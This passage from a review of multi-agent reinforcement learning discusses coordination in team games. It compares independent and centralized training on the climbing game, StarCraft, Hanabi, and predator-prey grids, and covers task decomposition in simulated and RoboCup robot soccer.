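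The researchers also examined the agent's external memory on 1,000 maps. Once an agent had found both bases, it mostly read memories it had stored near their entrances. In one match, it first recalled its own recent path, but later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opposing base. This is clear evidence that the agent retrieved information about places it could no longer see, which is useful on an unfamiliar map, but not that it remembered what its teammate was doing.

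### What a probe can and cannot show

A high probe score means that a simple classifier can read a fact from the network's state, but the agent may not use that fact to choose its actions. For example, the state may contain information about a wall's color simply because the wall was in the image. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so the researchers also probed an untrained agent for comparison.

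Jaderberg and colleagues measured how strongly individual neurons, the policy and the value estimate responded to small changes in each pixel. This shows which parts of the image affected the network, but not what a particular neuron contributed to the agent's decisions. A stronger test, which they did not run, would change the neuron for "teammate has the flag" during a match and check whether the agent began to act as if its teammate had the flag.

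Their pixel analysis also raises doubts about where agents got some of their information. One neuron tracked whether an opponent was holding a flag. It responded first to the opponent carrying the flag and then to both opponents. After the agent's team tagged the carrier and returned the flag, the neuron responded to the on-screen display, which includes the status of the flags. An agent can also tell from its rewards when its teammate picks up a flag. It might therefore have information about its teammate without watching them or inferring anything from their behavior.

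The scores of 91% and 70% don't show whether pixels change what a team must learn either, because both agents learned from images and they differed in their rewards, networks and training partners. An agent trained on features as limited as those images might have developed much the same memory.

### Soccer through a robot's camera

Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide more direct evidence about limited sight. They trained humanoid robots 51 centimeters tall to play one against one, using sensors for the robot's own movements and a head camera whose images had only 40 × 30 pixels. The robots trained in a simulator with backgrounds made from photographs of the real pitch, then played on that pitch without further training.

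The researchers first trained one policy to get up from the floor and another to score. These acted as teachers for a final policy, which learned to play against earlier versions of itself. During training, a critic received the true positions of the ball, the opponent and the goal, which the player never received. A central critic for a team works on the same principle.

The researchers also reused experience from earlier training runs, which made learning faster and improved the final result. They tested whether this experience could come from a player that received true positions instead of images. As that player moved, the simulator recorded what its camera would have shown. These recordings helped the vision-based player, but clearly less than recordings from another vision-based player. According to the researchers, a player that always has the ball's position doesn't need to turn its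 head toward the ball, so its experience contains few good examples of looking.

This supports the view that limited sight changes what an agent must learn, because good play with full information was not enough of a guide to good play through a camera. Copying position-based players succeeded in Jain and colleagues' soccer exercise, but there the screen showed the action from outside and included a map, so the copying players did not need to turn and search for the ball.

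The robots learned to search for the ball and follow it with their heads, although no reward depended on where they looked. In one simulated test, the researchers let the player move only its head while a ball rolled away at up to one meter per second. It kept the ball in view much better than a player whose head was fixed. Probes could predict the ball's position after the robot kicked it out of sight. They were less accurate for the opponent, which could change direction at any moment. A teammate would presumably be hard to track for the same reason.

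The researchers compared this player with one that received true positions throughout. All the tests except the last took place in simulation.

| Test | Camera | True positions |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (meters per second) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Turning speed (radians per second) | 2.78 | 3.17 |
| Kicking power (meters per second) | 1.95 | 2.03 |
| Penalties scored in simulation | 86% | 82% |
| Penalties scored on real robots | 40% | 58% |

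The turning test started with the ball behind the player. The player given true positions could turn toward it at once, while the vision-based player had to search for it. In the walking test, the researchers placed the ball closer than in earlier work because the camera's small image didn't show it at the original distance. On the real robots, the vision-based player scored less often, but it took only 20 penalties, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

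The simulated results show that limited sight doesn't necessarily make a player much slower or less accurate, but they provide little evidence about teamwork. The opponent stood still during the penalties, and even in full matches each robot played without teammates, so it never had to find someone to pass to or guess where a teammate would run.

### Inferring what another player will do

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, studied agents in a wide range of games with other players. Each agent received a first-person image, a reading of whether it was holding something, and its own goal, but not the goals of the one or two other players. The agents learned to seek out other players and check what they were doing. In hide and seek, an earlier version of the agent stood still once it saw the other player and could lose them when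 they moved. A later version followed the other player closely and rarely lost sight of them. Because the goal in that game was to see the other player, this behavior is weaker evidence of learned information gathering than the robots' unrewarded head movements.

In one test, the agent had to get another player onto a particular area of the floor. The other player was trying to stay near the agent, so the agent only had to lead the way, but it failed. Stooke and colleagues explain that the agent had no access to the other player's goal, so it would have had to experiment and observe how that player reacted, which it did not do. After 100 million more steps of training on this task, which took about 30 minutes, it reliably led the other player there. The images therefore contained enough information for the task, but the agent had not initially learned how to use another player's reactions.

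## Whether independent learning costs a team its coordination

An agent that must infer another player's intentions from images could learn more easily if its training included that player's observations and actions. Independent learners don't get this information. They may settle for a safe way of playing that works with almost any partner and miss a better one that works only if both players choose it. This failure is clear in small games, but the evidence from larger games is mixed, partly because some of the standard tests required little coordination.

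### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used what they called the climbing game to demonstrate the problem. In each round, players A and B simultaneously choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table. The averages assume that the partner chooses at random, as learners mostly do at the start.

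| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| B's average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

An independent learner doesn't have this table, and its estimate for each action moves toward an average over its partner's choices:

Q(a) → Σ_b P(b) × payoff(a, b)

Here P(b) is how often the partner chooses b. The best outcome, 11, requires a0 and b0. But while B chooses at random, a0 often brings the penalty of −30, so A's average for a0 is (11 − 30 + 0) / 3, or −6.33. A therefore comes to prefer a2, B comes to prefer b2, and they receive 5.

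In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the players then improved one step at a time. While A keeps choosing a2, B can get 6 instead of 5 by switching to b1. Once B has switched, A can get 7 by switching to a1. They stay there because either player would lose by changing alone. If B chose only between b0 and b1, a0 would be A's best choice only if B chose b0 more than about 77% of the time. B has no reason to do that while A is choosing a1. Researchers call this kind of failure relative overgeneralization, because a player judges an action by its results across many partner choices instead of its result with the right one.

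### Why learning joint values may not help

A natural remedy is to let each player observe the other's choices and learn a value for all nine combinations. Claus and Boutilier called such players joint-action learners. A joint-action learner can discover that a0 and b0 together pay 11, but it still controls only its own action, so it has to reduce each row of the table to a single number:

EV(a) = Σ_b P(b) × Q(a, b)

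This is the same average that an independent learner estimates directly. In a simpler game with two equally good outcomes, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners over 100 trials. Joint-action learners could also be slowed down by their beliefs about the partner, since a learner that has seen its partner play b2 hundreds of times needs a lot of contrary experience before it expects b1.

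A more optimistic player would rate each action by its best possible outcome. In the climbing game, this gives 11 for both a0 and b0, so both players choose correctly. But optimism can fail if there are two best outcomes. Claus and Boutilier also studied a penalty game, which pays 10 if both players choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty k. Purely optimistic players did badly because neither could tell which of the two good actions the other would pick. Players who combined optimism with beliefs about their partner reached one of the best outcomes every time.

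Modern methods with central training can also settle on a lower-paying joint action. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested three independent methods and six with central training on 25 rounds of the climbing game. Earning 7 in every round totals 175, and earning 11 totals 275. All nine methods averaged between 170 and 195. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, though its results varied widely between runs. In the penalty game with k at −25 or lower, every method scored about 50 out of a possible 250, the score for always choosing the safe second action.

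The central methods failed because they either averaged over the partner's actions or couldn't represent the payoffs. MAPPO's central critic rates the team's situation, which never changes in these games, but not its combination of actions. MADDPG's critic receives both actions, but training still averages its ratings over what the partner currently does. QMIX's mixing rule can't represent payoffs like these. However, *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that a version of MAPPO with optimistic updates, which give less weight to worse-than-expected outcomes, reached the best result in the climbing game.

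A single controller for both players would not have this difficulty, because it could compare the nine combinations of actions and pick the best. Learning joint values is therefore a separate benefit from being able to choose the best joint action, and many methods with central training provide only the learned values.

### The StarCraft record

Claus and Boutilier designed the climbing game to be hard, so it can't show how often ordinary team games pose the same problem. Much of the early evidence came from the StarCraft combat scenarios on which Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced these scenarios in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) and found a clear advantage for some central methods. QMIX won more than 95% of battles in all five of the easiest scenarios, while independent Q-learning did poorly in four of them. One exception among the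 harder scenarios was a battle with 24 units on each side, where independent Q-learning easily found a winning strategy and the other methods struggled.

The advantage shrank once researchers tried a different independent method. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* tested independent PPO, or IPPO, whose critic receives only what its own unit observes. PPO limits how much a policy gains from any one round of updates. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one:

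r = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

With the setting used here, clipping removes any further gain from raising a good action's probability above 1.2 times its old value, or from lowering a bad action's probability below 0.8 times its old value. If a unit used to retreat half the time in some situation, the updates stop encouraging it to retreat more once the probability reaches 60%.

IPPO beat both QMIX and published MAPPO results on three difficult scenarios. But Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tuned both IPPO and MAPPO and found them almost equal. The table gives the median percentage of battles won in the two studies.

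| Scenario | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units against 24 | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 6 units against 8 | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| 8 units against 9 | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |

MAPPO's rise from 0% to 100% in the first scenario shows how much a method's performance can depend on implementation details. A central critic doesn't necessarily hurt performance, although the 2020 figures seemed to suggest that it did. But it gave little benefit in most of the 23 scenarios Yu and colleagues tested. The largest gap was in a battle of 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 94%, IPPO 70% and QMIX 39%.

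Clipping seems to be an important reason for IPPO's success. Without it, the agents did poorly in all six scenarios tested, and making smaller updates did not solve the problem. The researchers suggest that clipping blocks the most damaging updates, so teammates have a more stable environment to learn in. This would address non-stationarity but not relative overgeneralization, and IPPO still failed in a separate hunting game that penalized a player for attacking alone. The researchers suggest that IPPO does better in StarCraft because the units don't have to make one perfectly timed joint choice, since one unit can move into position and the others can respond a moment later.

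Teams can win some of the scenarios without any information about teammates or enemies. *SMACv2* (2022) describes training units that received only their own identity and the current time step. These units did significantly worse overall than units with normal observations, but still did well in a range of scenarios. A team can win those scenarios by memorizing a sequence of moves, because events unfold in much the same way each time. A high win rate there is therefore poor evidence that units respond to one another, regardless of how they were trained. This weakens both the early case for QMIX and the later case for IPPO.

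### Where a central critic made a difference

Central training has a clearer advantage in games where players lack important information about each other. Yu and colleagues also ran tests on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Players | MAPPO (central critic) | IPPO (local critic) | Difference |
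|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 2.29 |

The central critic made almost no difference with two players, but its advantage roughly doubled with each player added after the third. A local critic has to predict the team's score without access to its own player's cards, and in a larger team it has to account for more teammates' decisions.

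The same pattern appears in a simulated warehouse that Papoudakis and colleagues built, in which robots fetch shelves and see only a 3 × 3 area of the floor. With two robots in the smallest warehouse, MAPPO's average return was 21.2 and IPPO's was 20.2. With four robots, MAPPO reached 49.4 and IPPO 31.8. The researchers explain that four robots often block one another in the narrow passages, while two rarely do. In tasks where every agent observed everything, central critics had no extra information and the results were similar.

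Central training did not help every method. QMIX learned almost nothing in the warehouse, with average returns below 1. The researchers gave it only a tenth as much practice as the PPO methods because it can reuse stored experience, but independent PPO's large lead still shows that whether a method trains centrally or independently is a poor predictor of how well it will do.

A fully independent agent, which learns only from its own experience, would probably do somewhat worse than the IPPO agents did in the StarCraft, Hanabi and warehouse studies, because those agents shared a network. When Papoudakis and colleagues repeated their tests with separate networks, average returns fell in every environment except the small matrix games. The overall differences were not statistically clear, but several individual ones were large.

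### Two predators and two prey

Win rates and returns can't show whether teammates coordinate, since a team might win because each member plays well alone. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) therefore measured coordination directly. Two predators chased two prey on a grid of 5 × 5 or 8 × 8 squares. The researchers varied which side was faster and whether moving used stamina, which gave six settings on each grid. They trained each combination of methods for 200,000 episodes and repeated each main condition with ten random seeds, which also changed the positions of obstacles. Before measuring coordination, they wrote down twelve predictions and the rules for judging them.

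Each independent predator used Q-learning with its own table of values for five actions. Central Q-learning kept one table for the pair's 25 joint actions and learned from their combined reward. To choose an action, though, each predator averaged the table over its partner's possible actions, as a joint-action learner does in the climbing game. In another variant, both predators took the best joint action.

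The researchers used seven measures, including how often both predators were close to a capture and how often they approached a prey from opposite sides. The most demanding was whether "the pair beats its parts". If C is the number of captures per step, the measure is

(C_pair − C_random) − [(C_1 − C_random) + (C_2 − C_random)]

C_1 and C_2 are the capture rates when each trained predator hunts with a partner that acts randomly, and C_random is the rate for two random predators. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps, a trained predator and a random partner make 5, and the trained pair makes 9. The trained pair makes 7 more captures than the random pair. Each trained predator accounts for 3 of those on its own, so hunting together adds 1. A team counted as coordinated only if this measure was positive and the predators caught prey together or flanked it more often than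 random predators did.

By that standard, hardly any team coordinated. On the small grid, trained predators ended up together at captures more often than random ones in 20 of 24 cases, but they mostly came from the same side. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would do the same. Only two cases on the small grid met the full definition, both with independent predators, and neither met it once the predators stopped making occasional random moves. No case on the large grid met it.

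Central Q-learning produced no more coordination than independent learning and generally led to worse play. On the small grid, its predators caught prey together less often than independent ones in all 12 comparisons. Its predators also took up to 18 steps longer to capture prey, and its prey survived up to 24 fewer steps. Part of the shortfall came from the shared reward, which makes it hard to assign credit to individual agents. More training did not close the gap, at least on the small grid, where the gap roughly doubled with five times as much training in a three-seed follow-up.

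On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, acting on the best joint action cut the time to make the captures by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7, with improvements for all ten seeds. The predators also flanked more and outperformed their parts, although a later check found that they caught prey together no more often than predators moving at random. On the large grid, the same method made them 6% to 15% slower, probably because they had too little experience. The large grid has about 11.3 million states, compared with 280,000 on the small one, and in 80% to 94% of the states the predators visited there, they had never tried the joint action that their table rated best. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions tended to be rated higher than tried ones.

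The way the code broke ties between equally valued actions had a large effect on which method produced shorter matches. The usual code for independent Q-learning took the first action in the list, a move to the right, while the code for central Q-learning picked one at random. With these defaults, matches on the large grid between two independent teams ended sooner than matches between two central teams in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, the central matches were shorter in five of the six. Shorter matches don't necessarily mean better predators, since clumsy prey also shorten them, and most of the change came from the prey. When predators and prey were compared separately, independent learning consistently did better on that grid.

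Atif and colleagues measured coordination more carefully than most studies do, but their predators had little need to coordinate because one could capture prey alone. The researchers had programmed a version that required two predators but did not run it. Their results are good evidence that central learning doesn't automatically produce teamwork, but much weaker evidence about games that can't be won without teamwork.

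### Other recent comparisons

Atif and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by de Kock, Pretorius and Shock in which a central controller with ample experience found better solutions than independent learners, but lost this advantage in larger settings. This fits the predators' results on the two grids, since a controller can pick the best joint action only if it has tried enough joint actions.

Independent learners can also miss the best outcome through bad luck in their practice games. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, give an example in which two players choose A or B. Both receive 12 if they choose A and 2 if they choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A receives 0 and the other receives 6. Against a random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both should learn to choose A. But if both choose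 at random for four games, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they differ every time. Each has then received 0 for A and 6 for B, and moves toward B, although each may have tried both actions equally often.

Corrado and Hanna choose the players' actions centrally during training. Their program tracks which combinations of actions have come up too rarely and makes them more likely, while each player still updates its own policy. This raised the probability of reaching the best outcome by 10% to 20%. They regard it as a first step because the number of combinations grows quickly with team size.

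Other researchers have tried to give independent learners better information about their teammates without a central critic. In Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026), *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, each agent has a separate network and uses models that predict the consequences of its possible actions. The researchers trained these models beforehand by restarting a simulator from the same moment, trying every action and recording how the other agents responded. Over 30 seeds, the method had the highest average score in three small games, beating the best decentralized alternative by 0.33 to 10.67 points on a normalized scale. The researchers did not compare it with a centrally trained team. Training the models also required control of a simulator containing all the agents, so the learners were independent only after that stage.

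*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides a much broader set of tests, covering 16 independent and central training methods in 20 environments, with seven seeds each. Researchers can reward agents for their own results, the group's or a mixture, without changing the underlying game, to check whether a method's ranking depends on how closely the agents' interests align. But the environments model situations such as business alliances, and an agent's action is a single number, so they provide little evidence about players who have to find and follow their teammates.

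### The missing comparison in Capture the Flag

None of these comparisons tested teams that learn from first-person images. The StarCraft units received game-state features, and the predators received every player's exact position. Jaderberg and colleagues did not train a Capture the Flag team with a central critic or controller, and their self-play agents differed from the full FTW agents in too many ways to substitute for such a team.

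There is conflicting evidence on whether a central critic would have helped the FTW agents. The agents have limited views, and central critics have helped most when views are limited. But the agents trained in pairs, and a central critic added little for two Hanabi players or two warehouse robots. A player can also capture a flag alone. Independent training, with selection across the population, was good enough to beat strong human pairs, but it is unknown how much better the agents might have coordinated if they had trained with each other's information.

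## Whether a given decomposition helps or limits a team

A designer can also make coordination easier by dividing the game into subtasks, so that players don't have to learn everything at once. But the division may rule out good ways of playing, and RoboCup titles can't show how often that happens. In *Evolving Soccer Keepaway Players through Task Decomposition*, Whiteson, Kohl and colleagues (2005) ran a more controlled test, in which they kept the game and the basic learning algorithm the same and changed how much human help the players received.

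### Keepaway without ready-made skills

In this version of keepaway, three keepers stood around the edge of a circle with one taker in the middle, and scored a point for each completed pass rather than for time in possession. Unlike the keepers that Stone and colleagues trained, these started with no skills. They couldn't hold the ball, which bounced off them, and the direction of a kick depended on where the keeper stood relative to the ball. Their input was easier, though, since each keeper always received the exact positions of the ball and the other players.

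An evolutionary algorithm trained the keepers' neural networks. It kept a population of 100 candidates for each neuron, built networks by drawing one candidate from each population, and scored every neuron by how well its networks played. It then created the next generation from the best neurons. The taker started at 10% of the keepers' speed and became 5 percentage points faster whenever the networks averaged more than two passes per game.

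Whiteson and colleagues compared four methods:

- A single network learned the whole task. It turned nine numbers about the positions of the players and the ball directly into a direction and a speed.
- In coevolution, several small networks, one for each subtask, learned at the same time in real games. Each received the whole team's score.
- Layered learning, in its original form with frozen layers, trained most of the small networks in special exercises with their own rewards.
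- Concurrent layered learning used the same exercises, but all the earlier networks could change again during the last stage, which took place in real games.

The subtasks were intercepting the ball, passing at a chosen angle, judging whether a pass would succeed, and getting open. In the easier condition, a hand-coded decision tree chose among them. A keeper near the ball passed to the teammate with the better chance of receiving it. Any other keeper went to intercept if a teammate had announced a pass to it, and otherwise tried to get open. In the harder condition, a fifth network, called the switch, had to learn when to use each skill.

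Dividing the task only slightly increased the number of connections available for learning. The single network had 44 and the four small ones had 50 in total, calculated from the published numbers of inputs, neurons and outputs.

### More help was not always better

Each method had seven runs of 250 generations. Each generation took 20,000 games, so a run took five million games, plus the exercises for the layered methods. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple player by hand, which reached a taker speed of 50%.

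| Method | With the hand-coded tree | With a learned switch |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | Best overall, reached the hardest level | Little better than the single network |
| Concurrent layered learning | Nearly as good, reached the hardest level | Best, and the only method to beat the hand-coded player |
| Layered learning | Got further than the hand-coded player, but well behind the other two | Better than coevolution, but below the hand-coded player |

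The single network, which used neither the tree nor the switch, never advanced past the slowest taker. The researchers tried several network sizes and kept the best, so a poor choice of size probably does not explain this result.

The special exercises made the players worse when the tree was in place but were very useful without it. A likely reason is that a switch can't learn when to pass until the passing network works, while the passing network gets little useful practice until the switch selects it. The exercises solve this problem by teaching passing first, and the tree solves it by selecting each network in sensible situations from the beginning.

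The tree also handled much of the team's coordination by determining who went for the ball and who moved into space, and it relied on teammates announcing their passes. All three keepers used the same networks, so none could learn a specialized role. The experiment therefore shows how well players can learn skills within a human-written plan for teamwork, but not whether a learned plan could be better. It also tested only one way of dividing the game. A badly chosen set of subtasks might have performed no better than the single network, or even worse.

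### The interceptor that approached at an angle

The most informative difference was in how the keepers intercepted the ball. In layered learning, the interception network trained alone and received more reward the sooner it touched the ball. In coevolution, it learned to approach the ball from an angle. This took longer, but it put the keeper in a better position for the next pass, and the team scored more.

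Suppose a keeper can reach a loose ball in 10 steps by the fastest route, but arrives on the wrong side and needs 6 more steps to get around it before passing. A curved route that takes 13 steps and ends on the right side saves 3 steps overall. The exercise stops at the first touch, so its reward favors the 10-step route. Better training on that exercise can't lead to the curved route, because that route takes 3 steps longer to reach the ball.

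A designer could add a bonus for arriving on the right side, but would first have to realize that the side matters and work out how large the bonus should be. Coevolution did not require the designer to know this, because the interceptor was evaluated by the score of the whole game. Overlapping layers addressed the same kind of mismatch between the skills of UT Austin Villa's robots.

Coevolution and layered learning used the same four subtasks, so the division into subtasks can't explain the difference in their results. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish constraints, which rule out some solutions, from guidance, which makes some solutions easier to find without ruling out the rest. A training exercise is guidance if the skill it teaches can still change afterward. Freezing the skill turns the exercise into a constraint and makes the effects of any mistake in the exercise's reward permanent.

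These networks were tiny by present standards, so the single network's failure shows little about what an undivided network can learn today. It had four hidden neurons and no memory, and the far larger networks of the FTW agents later learned a team game without ready-made skills. But the problem with the interceptor doesn't depend on size, because a larger network with the same reward would only get better at taking the fastest route. The finding that harder tasks call for more help may also still hold, although many tasks that were hard in 2005 no longer are.

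### From human movement to two-a-side soccer

Sixteen years later, DeepMind researchers used exercises as guidance on a much larger scale. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play two against two. Each player controlled 56 joint movements and chose new joint positions every 30 milliseconds. The players received positions and speeds instead of images, and the ball bounced off the edges of the pitch, so play rarely stopped.

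Training had three stages. In the first, the players learned humanlike movement from about an hour and 45 minutes of motion recordings of human soccer players. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of four to eight seconds, trained a separate policy to imitate each clip, and combined the results into one network. This motor module turns a list of 60 numbers, called a motor intention, into joint movements. It stayed fixed from then on, so in the later stages the players only had to learn which intentions to send it.

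The second stage consisted of four single-player drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target. For each drill, the researchers then trained a simpler policy that isn't given the target to imitate the best player. The dribbling policy, for example, keeps the ball close but has no particular destination.

In the third stage, 16 agents played full matches against one another for 80 billion steps, or about 76 years of play at 30 milliseconds per step. They earned rewards for goals, for moving toward the ball and for moving the ball toward the opponents' goal. They also lost reward for playing very differently from all four drill policies. The full objective was

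J − λ E[ Σ_t D_KL(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄) ]

where J is the expected return from the rewards, π is the player's policy, and μ₁ to μ₄ are the drill policies. The weights β add up to 1, and λ sets how much the drills matter. D_KL measures how far the player departs from the mixture of drills. A player that matches one drill exactly pays little for ignoring the others. If the four weights are equal, the penalty in that case is at most log 4, or about 1.4 per step before multiplying by λ. The player can therefore dribble at one moment and shoot at the next, or do something else entirely if it brings in enough reward.

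Population-based training adjusted λ, the weights β and the sizes of the rewards, much as it had adjusted the FTW agents' rewards. In Whiteson's terms, the drills were guidance and the frozen motor module was a constraint. Liu and colleagues similarly contrast their drills, which only influence what the player learns, with layered learning, in which skills become fixed parts of the player.

The players are described as independent learners, but each team consisted of two copies of the same agent. Under the strict definition, this is a weak form of central training. However, the players did not receive each other's observations and had to watch a teammate to find out what it was doing.

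### Teamwork in the humanoid matches

During the first 24 hours of training, the players became faster and better at winning the ball, but both teammates often chased it at once. Teamwork improved later. By the end, exactly one teammate was close to the ball more than 85% of the time, 6% of touches were passes of at least five meters, and about 40% of those passes were longer than ten meters. Receivers also moved into positions from which a goal was more likely, according to a measure that analysts use for human soccer.

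The researchers also moved one object at a time to measure how much this changed the player's choice of action. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate. By the end of training, it had less than five times as much. In a separate test, they set up situations in which passing toward a teammate on one wing should help. The player with the ball kicked it to the correct side 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a player that ignored its teammate. So the players had learned to take their teammates into account, but in this test the effect was small.

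Removing parts of the training showed where human help mattered. Without the drills, the players never learned to move properly. In two of three experiments they rolled across the pitch, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. When they had the drills but were rewarded only for goals, they couldn't get up after a fall.

When Liu and colleagues added rewards for kicking toward a teammate and for spreading out, however, the players did worse overall than the standard ones, and the ball's average speed toward the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. This could mean that people are better at specifying useful movements than useful teamwork. But the researchers also suggest that a population of 16 may have been too small to tune the longer list of rewards, in which case better tuning might have made the extra rewards useful.

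### When a curriculum is a decomposition

A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues call their method "end-to-end learning", although people designed its three stages. Whether these stages count as a decomposition depends on what the curriculum changes.

The keepaway players practiced against a taker that gradually became faster. This was a curriculum without a decomposition, because every level was the same game with the same score, and nobody had to decide which skills the game required. The curriculum wasn't enough to make the single network succeed. The FTW agents' matchmaking was similar, since their opponents became stronger as they did.

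The humanoids' drills, by contrast, are a hand-specified decomposition of the training, although the finished player has no separate dribbling or shooting part. Someone had to decide that soccer involves following, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target, and then define success in each. Like an interception exercise, a drill can reward the wrong thing, but the risk is smaller here because the player can depart from the drills during full matches. The motor module is a stronger case of decomposition because its division between choosing a movement and carrying it out remains in the finished player.

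A curriculum can also cover a single subtask. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid to kick a ball repeatedly despite unreliable sensors. Its four training stages, which use a teacher and a student policy, all serve that one skill. The designer of such a system first separates kicking from the rest of the game, then divides the training for kicking into stages.

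### Learned behaviors inside a programmed robot

Robot soccer teams now use learned skills in ways that closely resemble the keepaway players with a decision tree. Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, describe a joint team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Texas at Austin. It played in RoboCup's Standard Platform League, in which every team used the same small humanoid robot. The researchers started with code from B-Human, a successful German team, which already handled vision, localization and walking. They then trained four behaviors and wrote rules for choosing among them:

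- If a teammate was upright and closer to the ball, the robot used the positioning behavior to move toward a spot that the researchers had defined.
- Near the ball in the opponents' goal box, it used the near-goal behavior.
- With an opponent within half a meter of the ball, it used the ball-duel behavior, which controls the robot's speed and direction precisely.
- Otherwise, it used the mid-field behavior, which chooses the angle of a kick and leaves the rest to B-Human's walk-and-kick skill.

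Dividing the behavior let the researchers train each part in a suitable simulator. Three parts learned in a fast, simple simulator that showed robots as rectangles. The near-goal behavior needed more precision, so it learned in a slower, more realistic simulator, where training a single robot over the whole pitch would have taken weeks. It learned to nudge the ball sideways into the goal, which worked better than stopping to kick. On real robots facing a goalkeeper and a defender, it scored in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for a version trained in the simple simulator. In the realistic simulator, the two versions did about equally well.

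The team won the 2024 Challenge Shield, the less competitive of the league's two divisions, with seven wins in eight games and 39 goals to 7. The rules also made it easy to change tactics between matches. After seeing the near-goal behavior succeed, the researchers had the robots use it in a larger area. The team beat the same opponent 2–1 in its first game and 8–0 in its last, although other changes may have contributed.

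To test the decomposition, Labiosa and colleagues removed one behavior at a time and had a robot try to score against two weakened opponents.

| Behaviors available | Goals in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| All four | 6 |
| Without near-goal | 4 |
| Without ball-duel | 3 |
| Without mid-field | 0 |

With just ten attempts each, only the loss of the mid-field behavior had a clear effect. The test also shows only that the parts were useful within this design. The researchers rejected a single network for the whole game because it would have needed too much computing, so they had none for comparison.

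The robots used learning to make many of their decisions, but they learned little about teamwork. None of the four behaviors was trained in matches between full teams, and the ball-duel behavior was trained with two robots and no opponents. Each robot chose its behavior without considering its teammates' choices, so roles could switch back and forth quickly. Labiosa and colleagues list training for team behavior as future work.

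### What the 2025 and 2026 champions learned

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in RoboCup had been for single components of hand-designed systems.

That project's own robots started with fewer ready-made skills, but played only one against one. The leading teams of 2025 and 2026 have since switched to learned control for nearly all of the robot's movement, but people still write the strategy.

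In 2026, the Standard Platform League merged with RoboCup's Humanoid League to form the Humanoid Soccer League. B-Human won the middle-size division ahead of HTWK Robots from Leipzig, according to AIhub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026). The Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026) lists Tsinghua Hephaestus, from Beijing, as another champion. Before the tournament, each of the three teams described its software in its own *Software Survey 2026* (2026).

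| Team | Learned | Programmed |
|---|---|---|
| B-Human | Walking and kicking, with standing up planned | Three levels of behavior, including roles and team tactics |
| HTWK Robots | Walking and kicking | A list of modules, in which the first one that fits the situation takes control |
| Tsinghua Hephaestus | Walking and other movements, such as kicking and standing up | Behavior trees, which choose actions through branching rules |

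B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) records that reinforcement learning policies had replaced all the team's earlier walking, kicking and standing-up motions by the time it released its 2026 code. This was a recent change in the sport. The team that won the adult-size title in 2024 calculated its robots' movements from physical models, as described in *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

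B-Human now divides kicking between a network, which controls the robot's joints, and other code, which decides where the ball should go. The network receives the ball's position and speed, the state of the joints, and the direction and strength of the kick it should make, according to B-Human's *RL Walking and Kicking*. It then sets the joint positions 50 times a second. In training, the robot learns to walk to the ball, move around it and kick it as a single task (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026, *Team Description for RoboCup 2026*). The robot can therefore discover that a slower approach makes for a better kick, which the separately trained keepaway interceptor could not. It still can't discover that a different kick would suit its teammate better, because other code chooses the direction.

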